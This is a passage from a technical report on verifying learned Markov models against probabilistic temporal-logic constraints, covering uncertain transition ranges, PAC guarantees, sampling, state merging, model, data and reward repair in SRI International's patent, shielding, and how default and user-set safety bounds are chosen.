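For the robot, η is 0.002, because the breakdown probability rises by 0.001 and the probability of continuing falls by 0.001. The search ends at each step with probability 0.01, so the limit is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2, while the true difference is 0.08. For the message, the limit is about 0.002. The growth factor ℓ/c is about 100 for the robot and 1 for the message.

### Checking a range of models

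The developer can give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate and have the checker compute the worst case. If the robot breaks down with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 per step and finds the charger with a probability between 0.008 and 0.010, its probability of eventually breaking down is between 0.09 and 0.20. The constraint P≤0.25 [F broken] passes, and P≤0.15 [F broken] is undecided.

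*Model-checking Markov chains in the presence of uncertainties* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2006) distinguishes two ways to interpret ranges of transition probabilities. In one, each transition has a fixed but unknown probability within its range. In the other, an adversary chooses new probabilities from the ranges each time the system visits a state. For a sensor with an error rate between 10% and 30%, the probability of a wrong reading followed by a right one is between 9% and 21% if the rate is fixed, but between 7% and 27% if it can change between readings.

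The fixed interpretation suits a stable system with limited data, and the changing one suits a system whose surroundings vary. The changing interpretation is also safe for a stable system because it includes every fixed value, but it may reject a model that should pass.

Computation is another reason to accept the stricter test. According to *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains*, checking PCTL on chains with intervals is known to be NP-hard and co-NP-hard, so an exact method is unlikely to be fast on every large model. The paper proposes a faster procedure that does not always reach a verdict. Puggelli and colleagues (2013) showed that the check takes polynomial time for MDPs if an adversary may choose new values at each step.

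The method also accepts convex sets of probabilities, which can describe the uncertainty more accurately than separate intervals. Intervals allow several probabilities to take their worst values at once, even if the data make that combination very unlikely, whereas a convex set can exclude it.

### Guarantees for a whole learned chain

A developer may want to learn a chain once and then check many formulas on it. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees are designed for this. Under such a guarantee, the result computed on the learned model is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

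Bazille and colleagues prove that no method can give such a guarantee for all formulas of linear temporal logic at once, however much data it uses. Suppose, for example, that a coin's true probability of heads is 0.501 and the learned one is 0.5. A very long formula can describe all sequences of a million tosses with more than 500,500 heads. Its probability is about 84% for the real coin and 16% for the model. If the model's error were smaller, a longer formula would still produce a similar gap.

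They do obtain a guarantee for computation tree logic (CTL), the non-probabilistic logic from which PCTL developed. It covers the probability of a path formula such as F collision or ¬flooded U exit, so a developer can use it for a constraint with a single probability bound, but not for one with nested bounds, because a tiny error can move a state across the inner bound, as in the earlier example of recovery from faults.

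The guarantee requires the developer to know the states and the possible transitions, and to be able to restart the system to collect separate runs. The runs must also visit every state with more than one possible next state often enough, and the number of visits needed grows with the square of the growth factor. For the robot, the paper's formula gives about 1.5 million steps for 95% confidence that the error is below 0.05. If the developer only wants the probability of a breakdown, about 340 complete runs, or some 34,000 steps, are enough. The general guarantee may require even more steps than the formula gives, because the published derivation seems to limit only the largest single error out of each state, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the sum of those errors.

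Growth factors are much larger for systems that change slowly. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured factors between 10 million and 100 million in data from a driving simulator, where the car's state almost never changed from one step to the next. The general guarantee depends on the square of the growth factor, so it is unattainable when the factor is this large.

Some systems can't be restarted, so the developer has only one long recording. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the length needed to learn the whole chain depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the chain is and on how often the chain visits its rarest state. If the system spends one step in 10,000 in some state, collecting 18,400 visits to that state takes about 184 million steps.

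The developer usually doesn't know in advance how quickly the influence of the chain's past states fades. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) estimates a measure of this from the data, extending an earlier method from chains with finitely many states to chains with continuous states. Developers can then calculate certain error bounds from the recording. Because these bounds so far concern the average error of a predictor trained on the data, they don't directly give an interval for a PCTL formula.

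A PAC guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, learn which input sequences are safe for a deterministic machine, one that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Their example is a coffee machine with four possible inputs. For sequences of five inputs, they find that 272 out of 1,024 are safe, but 1,000 samples give them a confidence of only 0.45. By their formula, a confidence of 0.95 would take about 11,000 samples, whereas trying each of the 1,024 sequences once would show for certain which are safe. The method can only be useful for machines with far too many sequences to try.

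### Sampling runs without learning a model

Statistical model checking tests the system directly instead of using a learned chain. The tester runs the system many times, records how often the property holds, and calculates a confidence interval for its probability. 18,400 runs give an accuracy of 0.01 under Hoeffding's bound, however many states the system has, and the tester doesn't need to know what the states are.

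Sampling has trouble with properties that have no time limit, and it needs many runs to estimate the probability of rare events. For example, estimating a failure probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 380,000 runs.

A learned chain can still miss rare events. Bazille and colleagues prove that, if every recorded run continues until the system either fails or returns to its starting state, a chain learned by counting gives a failure probability exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed. That probability is 0 if no recorded run failed. They conclude that learning can be as efficient as sampling for this kind of property, and the developer can also use the chain to answer other questions. The result also means that errors in the individual transition probabilities partly cancel out if they all come from the same complete runs. A developer who combines figures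 from separate component tests can't rely on this cancellation.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared model learning with statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by sampling the system. They gave two learning algorithms and a statistical model checker the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, on standard benchmark systems and randomly generated chains with known probabilities. Sampling was significantly more accurate. Learning worked well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but its results were sometimes far off on larger ones. For one protocol with very rare events, the learned models gave a probability of 0, and sampling was also ineffective.

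Learning probably did worse here than in the theory of Bazille and colleagues because these algorithms also had to work out the states, which the theory assumes the developer knows. The extra computation also took time that the statistical checker could spend on more runs.

Learning is still useful when the tester can't repeat the runs. Wang and colleagues learned models of three sensors in a water purification system from a single long recording. On 7,000 observations from another day, the models assigned an average probability of over 0.97 to the actual readings. However, the readings changed slowly, so a model that always predicted "no change" might also have scored well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the models can predict the rare changes that safety constraints are usually about.

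### States that leave out needed history

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. If the developer treats situations that lead to different futures as one state, the chain's probabilities will be wrong however much data there is.

Suppose a traffic light stays red for exactly ten steps and the model has a single "red" state. One red step in ten leads to green, so the estimated probability of a change approaches 0.1 as the data grow. For a light that has just turned red, the model then gives a 41% chance of green within five steps, when the true chance is 0%, and a 65% chance within ten steps, when the true chance is 100%. The model's average red phase is still ten steps, which is correct, so checking the average wouldn't reveal these errors.

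Wang and colleagues found a similar error in a protocol that elects a leader among several computers. The true probability of electing a leader within a given number of rounds rises in jumps, but the learned chain gave a smooth curve that was far off for three, four and five rounds. Sampling gave the right values because it doesn't depend on a choice of states.

Merging states can also hide a danger to one group. Suppose a hospital robot enters a lift lobby equally often from ward A and from ward B. It gets stuck there on 2% of trips from ward A and 20% from ward B, because it arrives from B facing the wrong way. A model with a single "lobby" state averages these to 11% for both wards. The model therefore satisfies the constraint P≤0.15 [F stuck] from either ward, although the real robot violates it on trips from ward B.

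The model's probability of getting stuck over all trips, 11%, is correct. The equality that Bazille and colleagues prove for complete runs holds for any set of recorded runs, so it doesn't depend on having the right states. A wrong set of states may therefore do no harm when the property is an eventual failure checked only from the initial state. It can still distort results for deadlines, states in the middle of a run and nested formulas. PAC guarantees don't cover an inadequate choice of states, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note.

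An engineer can test for missing history by splitting the counts by how the system arrived in a state. With 100 trips from each ward, the robot would get stuck about twice after coming from A and about 20 times after coming from B. If the ward had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than once in 10,000 tests, so the model should represent the lobby as two states.

Learning algorithms make similar comparisons automatically, but the result depends on their settings. One algorithm in the study by Wang and colleagues merges two histories if they end in the same observation and the probabilities of what follows are close enough. A setting called ε controls how close they must be. The two wards' probabilities differ by 0.18. With 1,000 trips from each ward, the algorithm allows a difference of 0.41 at ε = 1, so it would merge the two wards. At ε = 0.1 it allows 0.13, so it would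 keep them apart.

Another method scores each candidate model by how well it explains the data and subtracts a penalty for its size. The score that Wang and colleagues use is

log(probability of the data) − 0.5 × (number of states) × log(number of observations)

With 100 red phases and 100 green phases of ten steps each, replacing the single red state with ten states, one for each step of the red phase, raises the first term by about 325. The nine extra states add a penalty of about 34, so the method chooses the larger model. With only a few recorded phases, the penalty could exceed the gain, and the method would then choose too few states. Neither test can find an unrecorded cause, such as the direction the robot is facing, unless something in the robot's recorded history reveals it.

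A developer who already has a correct detailed model can merge states without changing any verdict. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, merge only states that behave alike, which preserves the PCTL properties that the model satisfies. In their case study, this made the model substantially smaller. Their method would keep the two kinds of arrival in the lift lobby separate because their chances of getting stuck differ.

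### When the world has changed

Even a correct model becomes outdated if the real probabilities change. Suppose traffic becomes heavier, so 20 percentage points of the lane changes that used to succeed on each side now end with the car slowing down. In the lane-change chain, the probability of slowing down rises from 0.1817 to

0.49 × 0.31 + 0.49 × 0.42 + 0.02 ≈ 0.38

The controller would now violate P≤0.2 [F reducedSpeed], which it satisfied before. If the developer had recorded 100,000 trips in the lighter traffic, the 95% interval for the probability of reaching reducedSpeed would run from about 0.179 to 0.184. That interval would be accurate for the lighter traffic, but the developer could not detect the change from it.

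A new policy can cause a similar problem even if its surroundings don't change. Gross points out that a policy trained to imitate an expert can reach states that the expert's data don't cover, and that its errors then build up. If the policy departs from the expert's behaviour on 1% of steps, about 39% of 50-step runs include at least one departure. A chain learned from the expert's runs has few or no counts for what happens after a departure.

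After release, the developer can detect changes in common events by continuing to count them. If the car slows down on 15 or more of 50 trips, the developer could take that as a sign that the traffic has changed. A count that high would occur about 3% of the time under the old conditions and about 90% under the new ones. Changes in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. If the collision rate rises from 1 in 10,000 trips to 1 in 1,000, the car will still complete 50 trips without a collision about 95% of the time. The developer therefore has to watch the more frequent events that lead to collisions, such as abandoned lane changes or late braking.

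The developer can also prepare for changes by widening the probability ranges in the model before checking it. For example, the range for the probability of abandoning a lane change could include values expected in heavy traffic, even if all the data come from quiet roads. The worst-case result then holds for any traffic whose probabilities fall within the ranges, but the developer has to judge how wide to make them to cover future conditions, because the recorded trips can't show this.

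## What can be done when a model fails its constraints?

When a model fails a constraint, the developer can change its probabilities, its training data or its reward function, or produce a new policy. SRI International calls the first three options model repair, data repair and reward repair. Any of them can make the model pass, but this is only useful if the real system changes in the same way or the repair corrects a mistake in the model. For example, a developer can make a car choose the left lane more often, which changes how the car behaves. If the developer instead raises the modeled probability that other drivers make room, those drivers behave as before and the model becomes less accurate.

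### Model repair

Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues introduced the repair problem for Markov models in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (2011). The engineer marks some states as controllable and adds unknown amounts to the probabilities of their outgoing transitions. In each state the amounts must sum to zero, so that the probabilities still sum to one, and no transition may appear or disappear. A program then looks for the amounts that make the model satisfy the formula with the smallest penalty. The penalty is typically the sum of the amounts' squares, with larger weights on changes the engineer would rather avoid.

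To set up this search, a parametric model checker computes the probability as an expression in the unknown amounts. It does so by removing states one at a time. When it removes a state s, it replaces each route through s with a direct transition:

P′(s₁, s₂) = P(s₁, s₂) + P(s₁, s) · P(s, s₂) / (1 − P(s, s))

The division accounts for runs that stay in s for several steps. For example, removing S3 from the lane-change chain raises the S1-to-S4 transition probability from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 / 0.90 = 0.11.

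Bartocci and colleagues demonstrate the method on Knuth and Yao's die, which they want to show a one with probability at most 1/8 instead of 1/6. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second tosses lead towards a one, and c the probability that the third toss produces it. If the third toss fails, the algorithm goes back to the second. Removing the states in between gives

P(one) = abc / (1 − b(1 − c))

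This is a rational function (one polynomial divided by another). With fair coins it equals 1/6. To reach 1/8 by biasing only the first coin, an engineer has to lower a from 0.5 to 0.375. Biasing all three coins, to about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.47, also gives 1/8 and reduces the sum of the squared changes by more than 60%.

The lane-change chain has two unknowns. The amount p moves probability from each lane change at S0 to staying in lane, and q moves probability from completing each lane change to slowing down. On the reconstructed chain, the probability of slowing down becomes

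(0.49 − p)(0.11 + q) + (0.49 − p)(0.22 + q) + 0.02 + 2p
= (0.49 − p)(0.33 + 2q) + 0.02 + 2p
= 0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq

which is the published polynomial. To satisfy P>0.8 [F reducedSpeed], Ghosh and colleagues minimised p² + q² and obtained p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601, the repair that falls just short of its bound. A margin would have cost little, since p = 0.375 and q = 0.055 give about 0.82.

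Nearly all of the change is in p because, in this model, a car that stays in its lane is certain to slow down. Even the smallest repair that p and q allow raises the controller's probability of staying behind the truck at S0 from 0.02 to 0.74.

A repair can change the probability of a whole path by more than it changes any single transition. If it raises two successive transitions from 0.9 to 0.99, the largest change is 0.09, but the probability of taking both rises from 0.81 to 0.98. Ghosh and colleagues say that a repair that changes no transition by more than ε also keeps the probability of every path within ε of its old value, which isn't true in general.

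### A repair that should have been possible

The search found no repair for P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed], but some small negative values of p and q would work. For example, p = −0.009 and q = −0.09 give a probability of 0.077, and q = −0.067 is enough with the same p. Some further restriction must have excluded these values.

SRI International's patent attributes the failure to a limit on the size of the changes, but the same procedure accepted a change of 0.36 for the other constraint. The solver could also have missed the solution. Bartocci and colleagues warn that nonlinear solvers search locally, usually starting from no change, so a failed search proves only that the problem is "locally infeasible". The analyst must then start again from another point or prove that no solution exists. Here, though, the probability falls steadily as p and q drop below zero, so a local search should have succeeded.

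The most likely explanation is that the solver allowed only positive values of p and q. The lowest probability it could reach would then be 0.1817, at p = q = 0. The next case in the patent application fits this explanation because, according to the copy on uspto.report, the repair succeeds once every transition has its own variable, which would let probability move in the other direction. However, the papers don't mention such a restriction, and their sensor-network example uses negative corrections, so the restriction, if it existed, applied only to the car.

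Some constraints cannot be met by repairing the model. Bartocci and colleagues give a chain whose probability of reaching certain states is (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3), where v is the only unknown. The minimum of this expression is 2/3, at v = 0, so no repair can satisfy an upper limit below 2/3.

### Larger models and decisions

Rational functions quickly become too complicated to handle. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, report that the original method failed immediately even on very small systems in their tests. They avoid the large expression by repairing the model in small steps:

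1. Compute the probability of reaching the unsafe state from every state.
2. If the probability from the initial state is low enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a state whose probabilities the engineer may change, and move some probability from its more dangerous next states to its safer ones.
4. Check the chain again and repeat.

Each step reduces the danger from at least one state and increases it from none. Suppose a developer wants the car to slow down with probability at most 0.15. In the lane-change chain, a car moving right slows down with probability 0.22, and a car moving left with probability 0.11. The developer can therefore shift probability from "right" to "left" at S0. With 0.78 for left, 0.20 for right and 0.02 for staying, the probability of slowing down is just under 0.15.

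Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot that chases an object between two places, where catching it at place 2 is dangerous. At first the robot moves at random, and from one starting position it makes the dangerous catch with probability 1/2. If it stays at place 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, the probability of a dangerous catch falls to 4/9. If it chooses place 1 with probability 0.9 at every step, that probability falls to 0.1. The repair changes only the robot's strategy, not the object's movements, so the real robot can carry it out.

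Greedy repair may not find the smallest overall change that satisfies the constraint, because it chooses each change by its local effect. Repairs can also interfere with each other, since improving a late state changes how dangerous the earlier states are, and repairs already made to those states may need revision. Pathak and colleagues therefore prefer to start near the end of a dangerous path.

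Repairing an MDP is harder because the worst policy can change during the repair. If the danger is 0.11 + u after one action and 0.22 after another, the first action is safer only while u is below 0.11. The SRI researchers propose dividing the possible values of the unknowns into regions, each with a single rational function, then solving each region separately and keeping the repair that changes the model least. Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, regard an exact solution as infeasible, and Pathak and colleagues describe their methods as approximate.

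### Data repair

Data repair changes the records a model learns from but not the learning method. In the SRI version, the program gives each trace a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the trace and 0 deletes it, and learns the chain from the weighted traces. Each transition probability is then a ratio of weighted counts, so a parametric model checker can again turn the constraint into an inequality. The program searches for the smallest deletion that satisfies the inequality.

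The patent applies this to P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed], using eight traces:

| Trace | Printed weight | Share kept after repair |
|---|---|---|
| S0, S1, S5 | 87.22 | 1 |
| S0, S1, S4 | 98 | 0.18 |
| S0, S1, S3 | 0.98 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S2, S6 | 76.44 | 1 |
| S0, S2, S4 | 19.6 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S2, S3 | 1.96 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S3, S4 | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| S0, S3, S3 | 0.2 | 1 |

With the weights as printed, the repair lowers the probability of slowing down from 0.43 to 0.098. The published equation for data repair also uses the weight of 98, which is probably a misprint for 9.8.

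The weight also affects the patent's claim that data repair fails if the developer may drop less than 20% of the data points. The claim fits the printed weights if each data point is a whole trace. Deleting the heaviest slowing trace, one of the eight traces, leaves a probability of 0.13, and deleting the two heaviest leaves 0.03. With the corrected weights, it would be enough to delete the single trace S0, S2, S4, which is 12.5% of the traces.

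The published repair keeps the trace in which the car stays behind the truck at unchanged speed but, as a side effect, deletes almost all of the trace in which the car stays and then slows down. A car that enters S3 in the repaired model remains there for about 11,000 steps on average, compared with 1.1 in the original. Hardly any cars enter S3, so the repaired model still satisfies the lane-change constraint from S0, even with a three-step deadline. It would violate the constraint with that deadline if S3 were also a starting state.

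A less drastic deletion avoids this. Dropping all of the trace S0, S1, S4 and a third of the trace S0, S2, S4 gives 0.099 with the printed weights and leaves the other six traces unchanged. The solver evidently did not find the smallest repair by the papers' own measure, which is the sum of the squares of the shares kept.

### The sensor network

Ghosh and colleagues also test both kinds of repair on a wireless network of nine sensors in a three-by-three grid. A message starts at one corner and has to reach the opposite one, from which it goes to the base station. Each sensor may ignore a message or fail to forward it. The constraint limits the expected number of forwarding attempts:

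R≤X [F delivered]

| Limit X | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | The learned model passes without repair |
| 40 | The learned model fails; model repair succeeds by lowering the probabilities of ignoring a message by 0.045 in the first and last rows and by 0.04 in the middle row |
| 19 | Model repair finds no solution; data repair succeeds |

For the limit of 19, 40% of the forwarding traces in the original data succeed. The data repair deletes almost all the failures, which raises the model's success rate to more than 99.99%. It also deletes most records of ignored messages at two sensors, which reduces the probability of ignoring a message there from 50% to about 5%.

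Repairing the model doesn't change the network. The unrepaired model failed the limit of 40, so the best estimate from the full data is still more than 40 attempts. The repaired model, which passes the limit of 19, would mislead anyone who used it to decide when to send an urgent message. Estimation error can't justify the change either, because even if the 40% came from only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%, far below the repaired value.

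### Reward repair

Reward repair changes the reward function used to choose the policy. Ghosh and colleagues first use inverse reinforcement learning to infer this function from an expert's behaviour, then change it so that the best policy follows a given rule.

In the overtaking example, the reward for each position depends on the lane (learned weight 0.38), the distance from the nearest unsafe position (0.29) and whether the car has completed the manoeuvre (1.21). With these weights, the best action directly behind the van is to drive forward into it. The repair is to find the smallest change in the weights that makes changing lane more valuable than driving forward in that position. Raising the distance weight from 0.29 to 0.39 is enough.

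This changes two of the policy's actions. The car now changes lanes when it is directly behind the van, and it returns to the right lane one position earlier after passing. The first change matters only if the car can start or end up directly behind the van.

The general method is more ambitious than this example. It begins with a probability P(U) for each run U, based on the reward and the environment, and reduces the probability of runs that break a rule:

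Q(U) ∝ P(U) · exp(−λ · [1 − φ(U)])

Here φ(U) is 1 if the run follows the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. If 10% of runs break the rule and λ is 5, the penalty reduces their share to about 0.07%. The developer then estimates a new reward function from Q.

The rule φ can use propositional logic, first-order logic or linear temporal logic, but not PCTL, because it must be true or false of a single run. "The car never collides" meets this requirement, but the PCTL formula P≤0.001 [F collision] doesn't, because it limits the share of runs that collide. The developer can still check the new policy's induced chain against a PCTL formula afterwards.

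That check is necessary because Q penalises bad luck the same way as bad choices. Suppose a car does everything right, but another driver hits it in 1% of runs. With a large enough λ, these runs almost disappear from Q, but no reward function for the car can prevent them. The new reward also uses only the old one's features, so the resulting policy may not reproduce Q even where the car has a choice.

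### When is a repair legitimate?

A probability in a learned chain may describe what the controller chooses, how its surroundings respond, or a mixture of both. If the developer changes a probability that describes the controller's choices and makes the same change in the controller, the real system changes too, but changing an estimate of the surroundings without new evidence changes only the model.

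Bartocci and colleagues' method allows for this distinction because a repair may change only the states that the engineer marks as controllable. In the SRI papers, the decision depends on the application, such as which part of a car controller the developer can modify. The calculation works the same way even if the engineer marks the weather as controllable, so the safeguard depends on the engineer's judgement.

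In the lane-change chain, p changes the car's choice at S0, so a developer can implement it. A developer can also implement a positive q, since the car can deliberately abandon more lane changes and slow down. A negative q requires the car to complete more lane changes, which may not be possible if it was abandoning them because another vehicle was in the way.

The repair for P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed] depends on a negative q. With p = −0.009 and q = −0.067, the probability that the car slows down is just under 0.1, but if only the change in p is real, it is 0.167. Choosing lanes differently isn't enough, because even the safest choice, always going left, gives 0.11. If traffic determines how lane changes turn out, no policy in this model can satisfy the constraint. Data repair satisfied the same constraint by deleting records of cars that slowed down.

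A change to an environmental probability can still be useful as a design target. Under the repair for the limit of 40 in the sensor network, the sensors would have to ignore messages 4 to 4.5 percentage points less often. Depending on the cause, an engineer can change a software setting or replace weak batteries with better ones. The developer should then measure the new rates and check a model built from them before accepting the network.

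Deleting data is legitimate if there is evidence that the data is wrong, apart from its effect on the verdict. SRI International mentions noise, errors and malicious injections, and suggests removing outliers and filtering the data with a model of the physical world. A trace in which a car jumps 50 metres in a hundredth of a second is probably wrong whether or not it ends in a collision. The developer should choose the rule for deleting such traces before running the check and apply it equally to successes and failures. SRI's version of data repair instead selects traces by how much removing them helps the model pass.

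The program can still list traces to investigate. If a few records account for most of a failure, someone who knows the sensors can check those records for faults, and the developer can restore all that turn out to be sound. The SRI method also lets the developer mark trusted records that the program must keep.

Deleting training examples is also legitimate when the controller learns by imitation. If some human drivers tailgated in the recordings, deleting those examples can produce a policy that tailgates less. This applies only to records of choices that the controller will copy. Deleting recordings in which another car refused to make room for a driver who signalled correctly won't make other drivers give way.

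The patent also allows structural repairs, such as splitting a state or adding a transition. Splitting can make a model more accurate, for instance by using separate states for the hospital robot's arrivals from ward A and from ward B. The developer should base such a split on differences in how the two groups behave in the data, and keep it even if it makes the constraint fail.

Reward repair avoids most of this problem because it doesn't change the environment's probabilities and produces a policy that the developer can install. The new policy's safety still depends on how accurate the MDP is, and the policy may take the system into states that the old data barely cover.

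### Finding a policy that passes

A developer with an MDP can compute whether any policy satisfies the constraint before repairing anything. In the sepsis benchmark, the highest attainable survival probability is 0.8751, so no retrained policy can satisfy P≥0.9 [F survived]. The hospital would need a treatment outside the 25 available actions, better information about each patient or a different constraint. Repairing the model to reach 0.9 would mean assuming that the treatments work better than the records suggest.

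If a policy passes the constraints, the model checker can return it. This is often the best solution for a small MDP, because it changes only the system's choices and the policy has a calculated probability. For a large MDP, the developer may have to search a smaller set of options.

*Model Repair Revamped* treats repair as such a search. The engineer defines a family of candidate models, for example by listing the permitted settings of a controller. With three settings in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion candidates, too many to check one by one. The paper outlines two ways to reduce the work. One checks a simplified model that represents a group of candidates, and splits the group if the result is inconclusive. The other checks a single candidate and, if it fails, uses the counterexample to reject others that fail for the same reason. If the engineer lists only settings that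 the real controller has, the developer can carry out any repair in the family.

### Retraining with the constraint

When the MDP is too large to solve, the developer can retrain the policy with the constraint included, using the failed check to find which runs contribute most to the failure. In the lane-change chain, the most likely path to slowing down is S0, S2, S4, with a probability of 0.098, more than half of the total. The developer could then train the policy more on moves to the right or raise the penalty for abandoning them.

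Some evidence suggests that feedback from a model checker helps. In the taxi study, a language model corrected a network on its first try after Storm's output showed that the network failed its fuel constraint. But that was a single case in a small grid world, and the correction came from rewriting weights rather than from ordinary training.

### Shielding

A shield is a program that blocks actions that are too risky and lets the policy choose among the rest. To build a probabilistic shield, an engineer uses a model checker to compute, for each action in each state, the probability of danger if the system takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold.

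If slowing down is the danger, the lane-change values at S0 are 0.11 for "left", 0.22 for "right" and 1 for "stay". A threshold of 0.2 permits only "left". A threshold of 0.25 also permits "right", so the policy can choose the less crowded side, but the overall probability of slowing down may then be as high as 0.22.

The small risks that a shield permits add up over a longer task, so a developer who needs to bound the risk of a whole run should check the Markov chain induced by the policy and the shield together.

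A shield can work during training, after release or both. During training it prevents dangerous experiments, but it may leave the policy with no experience of the situations that follow a mistake. If the developer removes the shield before release, the policy can choose actions that the shield used to block. The sepsis study gives little evidence for shielded training, because its network had already learned from the optimal policy.

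A shield used after release is a kind of wrapper, so the SRI inventors' objections to wrappers apply to it, though not always as strongly. For a small MDP, the engineer can compute all the values in advance, so the shield only has to look up the current state. A large MDP may require calculations during operation, usually over a limited number of future steps, and the shield can then miss dangers further ahead.

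A shield also depends on the probabilities in its MDP. If the developer has repaired the model by deleting records of failed lane changes, the shield will permit lane changes that it should block. The developer therefore needs to build the shield from the unrepaired estimates, or from the worst values within their confidence intervals.

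## Which constraints are defaults, and which may users set?

Constraints that protect other people are best set as defaults, which apply to every model unless someone with authority changes them. Users can then add constraints or tighten the defaults, but not relax them. SRI International's patent allows both default and user-set constraints but gives no rule for conflicts between them.

### What the patent provides

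SRI International describes default constraints as a way to guarantee a level of reliability or correctness. An operator or user can enter further constraints through a user interface, and the system can store them as that person's preferences. The trust threshold, which a model's trust score must exceed, can be the operator's default or a value a user enters, and some versions of the system adjust it dynamically.

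None of the patent's 21 claims mentions defaults, stored preferences or an order of priority. The main claims require at least one constraint, and a few add an interface that can receive constraints or turn ordinary language into formulas. The description says the user may change constraints "to the extent possible" after a failure, but doesn't explain who decides what is possible.

A rule for which constraints users may set is necessary because one person may benefit from a loose constraint while others bear the risk. If a car drives faster, a passenger in a hurry benefits, but pedestrians are at greater risk. The limit on collisions should therefore be a default, while passengers can set the constraints on punctuality and smoothness, which mostly affect them. A limit on the risks of a medical treatment is harder to classify. It protects the patient, who may have good reasons to accept more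 risk, so a hospital might let patients relax it within a fixed range.

Stored preferences also mean that one policy may have to satisfy thousands of users. If their constraints differ only in the probability bound, the checker can compute P=? [F≤10 arrived] once and compare the result with each user's bound. The same calculation gives the probabilities for all shorter deadlines. When two people share a car, the simplest rule is to apply both sets of constraints, although these may conflict.

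### Exceptions to a constraint

In the patent, a constraint can have "trust parameters", which permit a violation until some condition is met, as when a car may speed for a certain period while overtaking. The earlier formula for this exception, P≥0.999 [G (speeding → overtaking)], covers the circumstances but not the period. Adding a limit of ten steps gives

P≥0.999 [G (speeding → (overtaking ∧ P≥0.99 [F≤10 ¬speeding]))]

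This means that, with probability at least 0.999, the car speeds only while overtaking, and only in states from which it is at least 99% likely to return to the speed limit within ten steps.

The label "overtaking" needs a definition that the policy can't exploit. If the label is true whenever the controller is in its overtaking mode, a policy that earns rewards for speed may learn to stay in that mode. A definition based on the positions of the two vehicles avoids this. The car could also slow down for one step and then speed again, which would keep each spell of speeding short without limiting the total time spent speeding. To limit the total, the engineer can assign a cost of 1 to every speeding step and bound the expected sum with the R operator.

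An exception always weakens a constraint. Any model that satisfies P≥0.999 [G ¬speeding] also satisfies the version with the exception, but the reverse isn't true. So only someone with the authority to relax a default should be able to add an exception to it.

### Where default bounds come from

SRI International says the numbers come from regulations and cost-benefit analysis, but gives no figures. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure that would destroy a large aircraft is less than one in a billion per flight hour. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which covers industrial control systems, has four levels for safety functions that operate continuously. The lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one per 100 million.

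PCTL limits probabilities, so an engineer has to convert an hourly rate λ into a probability for a run of t hours:

p = 1 − exp(−λt)

With one failure per 1,000 hours and an eight-hour shift, p is 0.797%. When λt is this small, multiplying the two numbers gives almost the same answer, here 0.8%. The aviation target over a ten-hour flight becomes

P≤0.00000001 [F aircraftLost]

The conversion assumes the risk is the same in every hour. If most of the risk comes from take-off and landing, a short flight is almost as dangerous as a long one, and a limit per flight makes more sense.

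Bounds this small are hard to check. If the model takes ten steps per second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 steps, and the average risk per step must stay below about 3 in 100 trillion. A checker that stops when its values change by less than a millionth is too imprecise to verify this. Recordings can't confirm the bound either, since showing a rate below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure.

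A learned component usually has to meet only part of such a target. Suppose the whole system may have one collision per 10 million hours, and a separate emergency brake prevents all but 1 in 1,000 of the collisions that the learned controller would cause. The controller may then make one error that would cause a collision per 10,000 hours, which a developer could confirm with about 30,000 hours of error-free driving. The calculation is invalid if the controller and the brake can fail for the same reason, such as fog on a camera they share.

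Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of making a system safer with the harm this prevents. Suppose a collision costs $100,000 and a company can choose among three levels of safety:

| Collision probability per trip | Cost of safety measures per trip | Expected cost of collisions per trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| 0.0001 | $200 | $10 | $210 |

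The total is lowest at 0.001, so the company would choose that as its default. If a collision costs $1 million, the totals become $10,000, $1,050 and $300, and the best default is 0.0001. The bound therefore depends on how the analyst values an injury. The total also doesn't show who pays, and customers may save money while pedestrians face more risk, which is another reason not to let customers set a collision limit.

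### Combining the two kinds

The simplest way to combine default and user-set constraints is to require a model to satisfy all of them. A user then can't weaken a default, whatever formula they enter. If the default is P≥0.95 [F≤10 arrived] and a user enters P≥0.90 [F≤10 arrived], the model must still meet the 0.95 bound. The interface should make this clear, or the user may believe the looser bound applies.

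An interface can often tell whether a user has tightened a default by comparing the numbers:

| Default | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.95 [F≤10 arrived] | P≥0.99 [F≤10 arrived] | P≥0.90 [F≤10 arrived] |
| P≥0.95 [F≤10 arrived] | P≥0.95 [F≤5 arrived] | P≥0.95 [F≤20 arrived] |
| P≤0.01 [F≤100 collision] | P≤0.001 [F≤100 collision] | P≤0.05 [F≤100 collision] |
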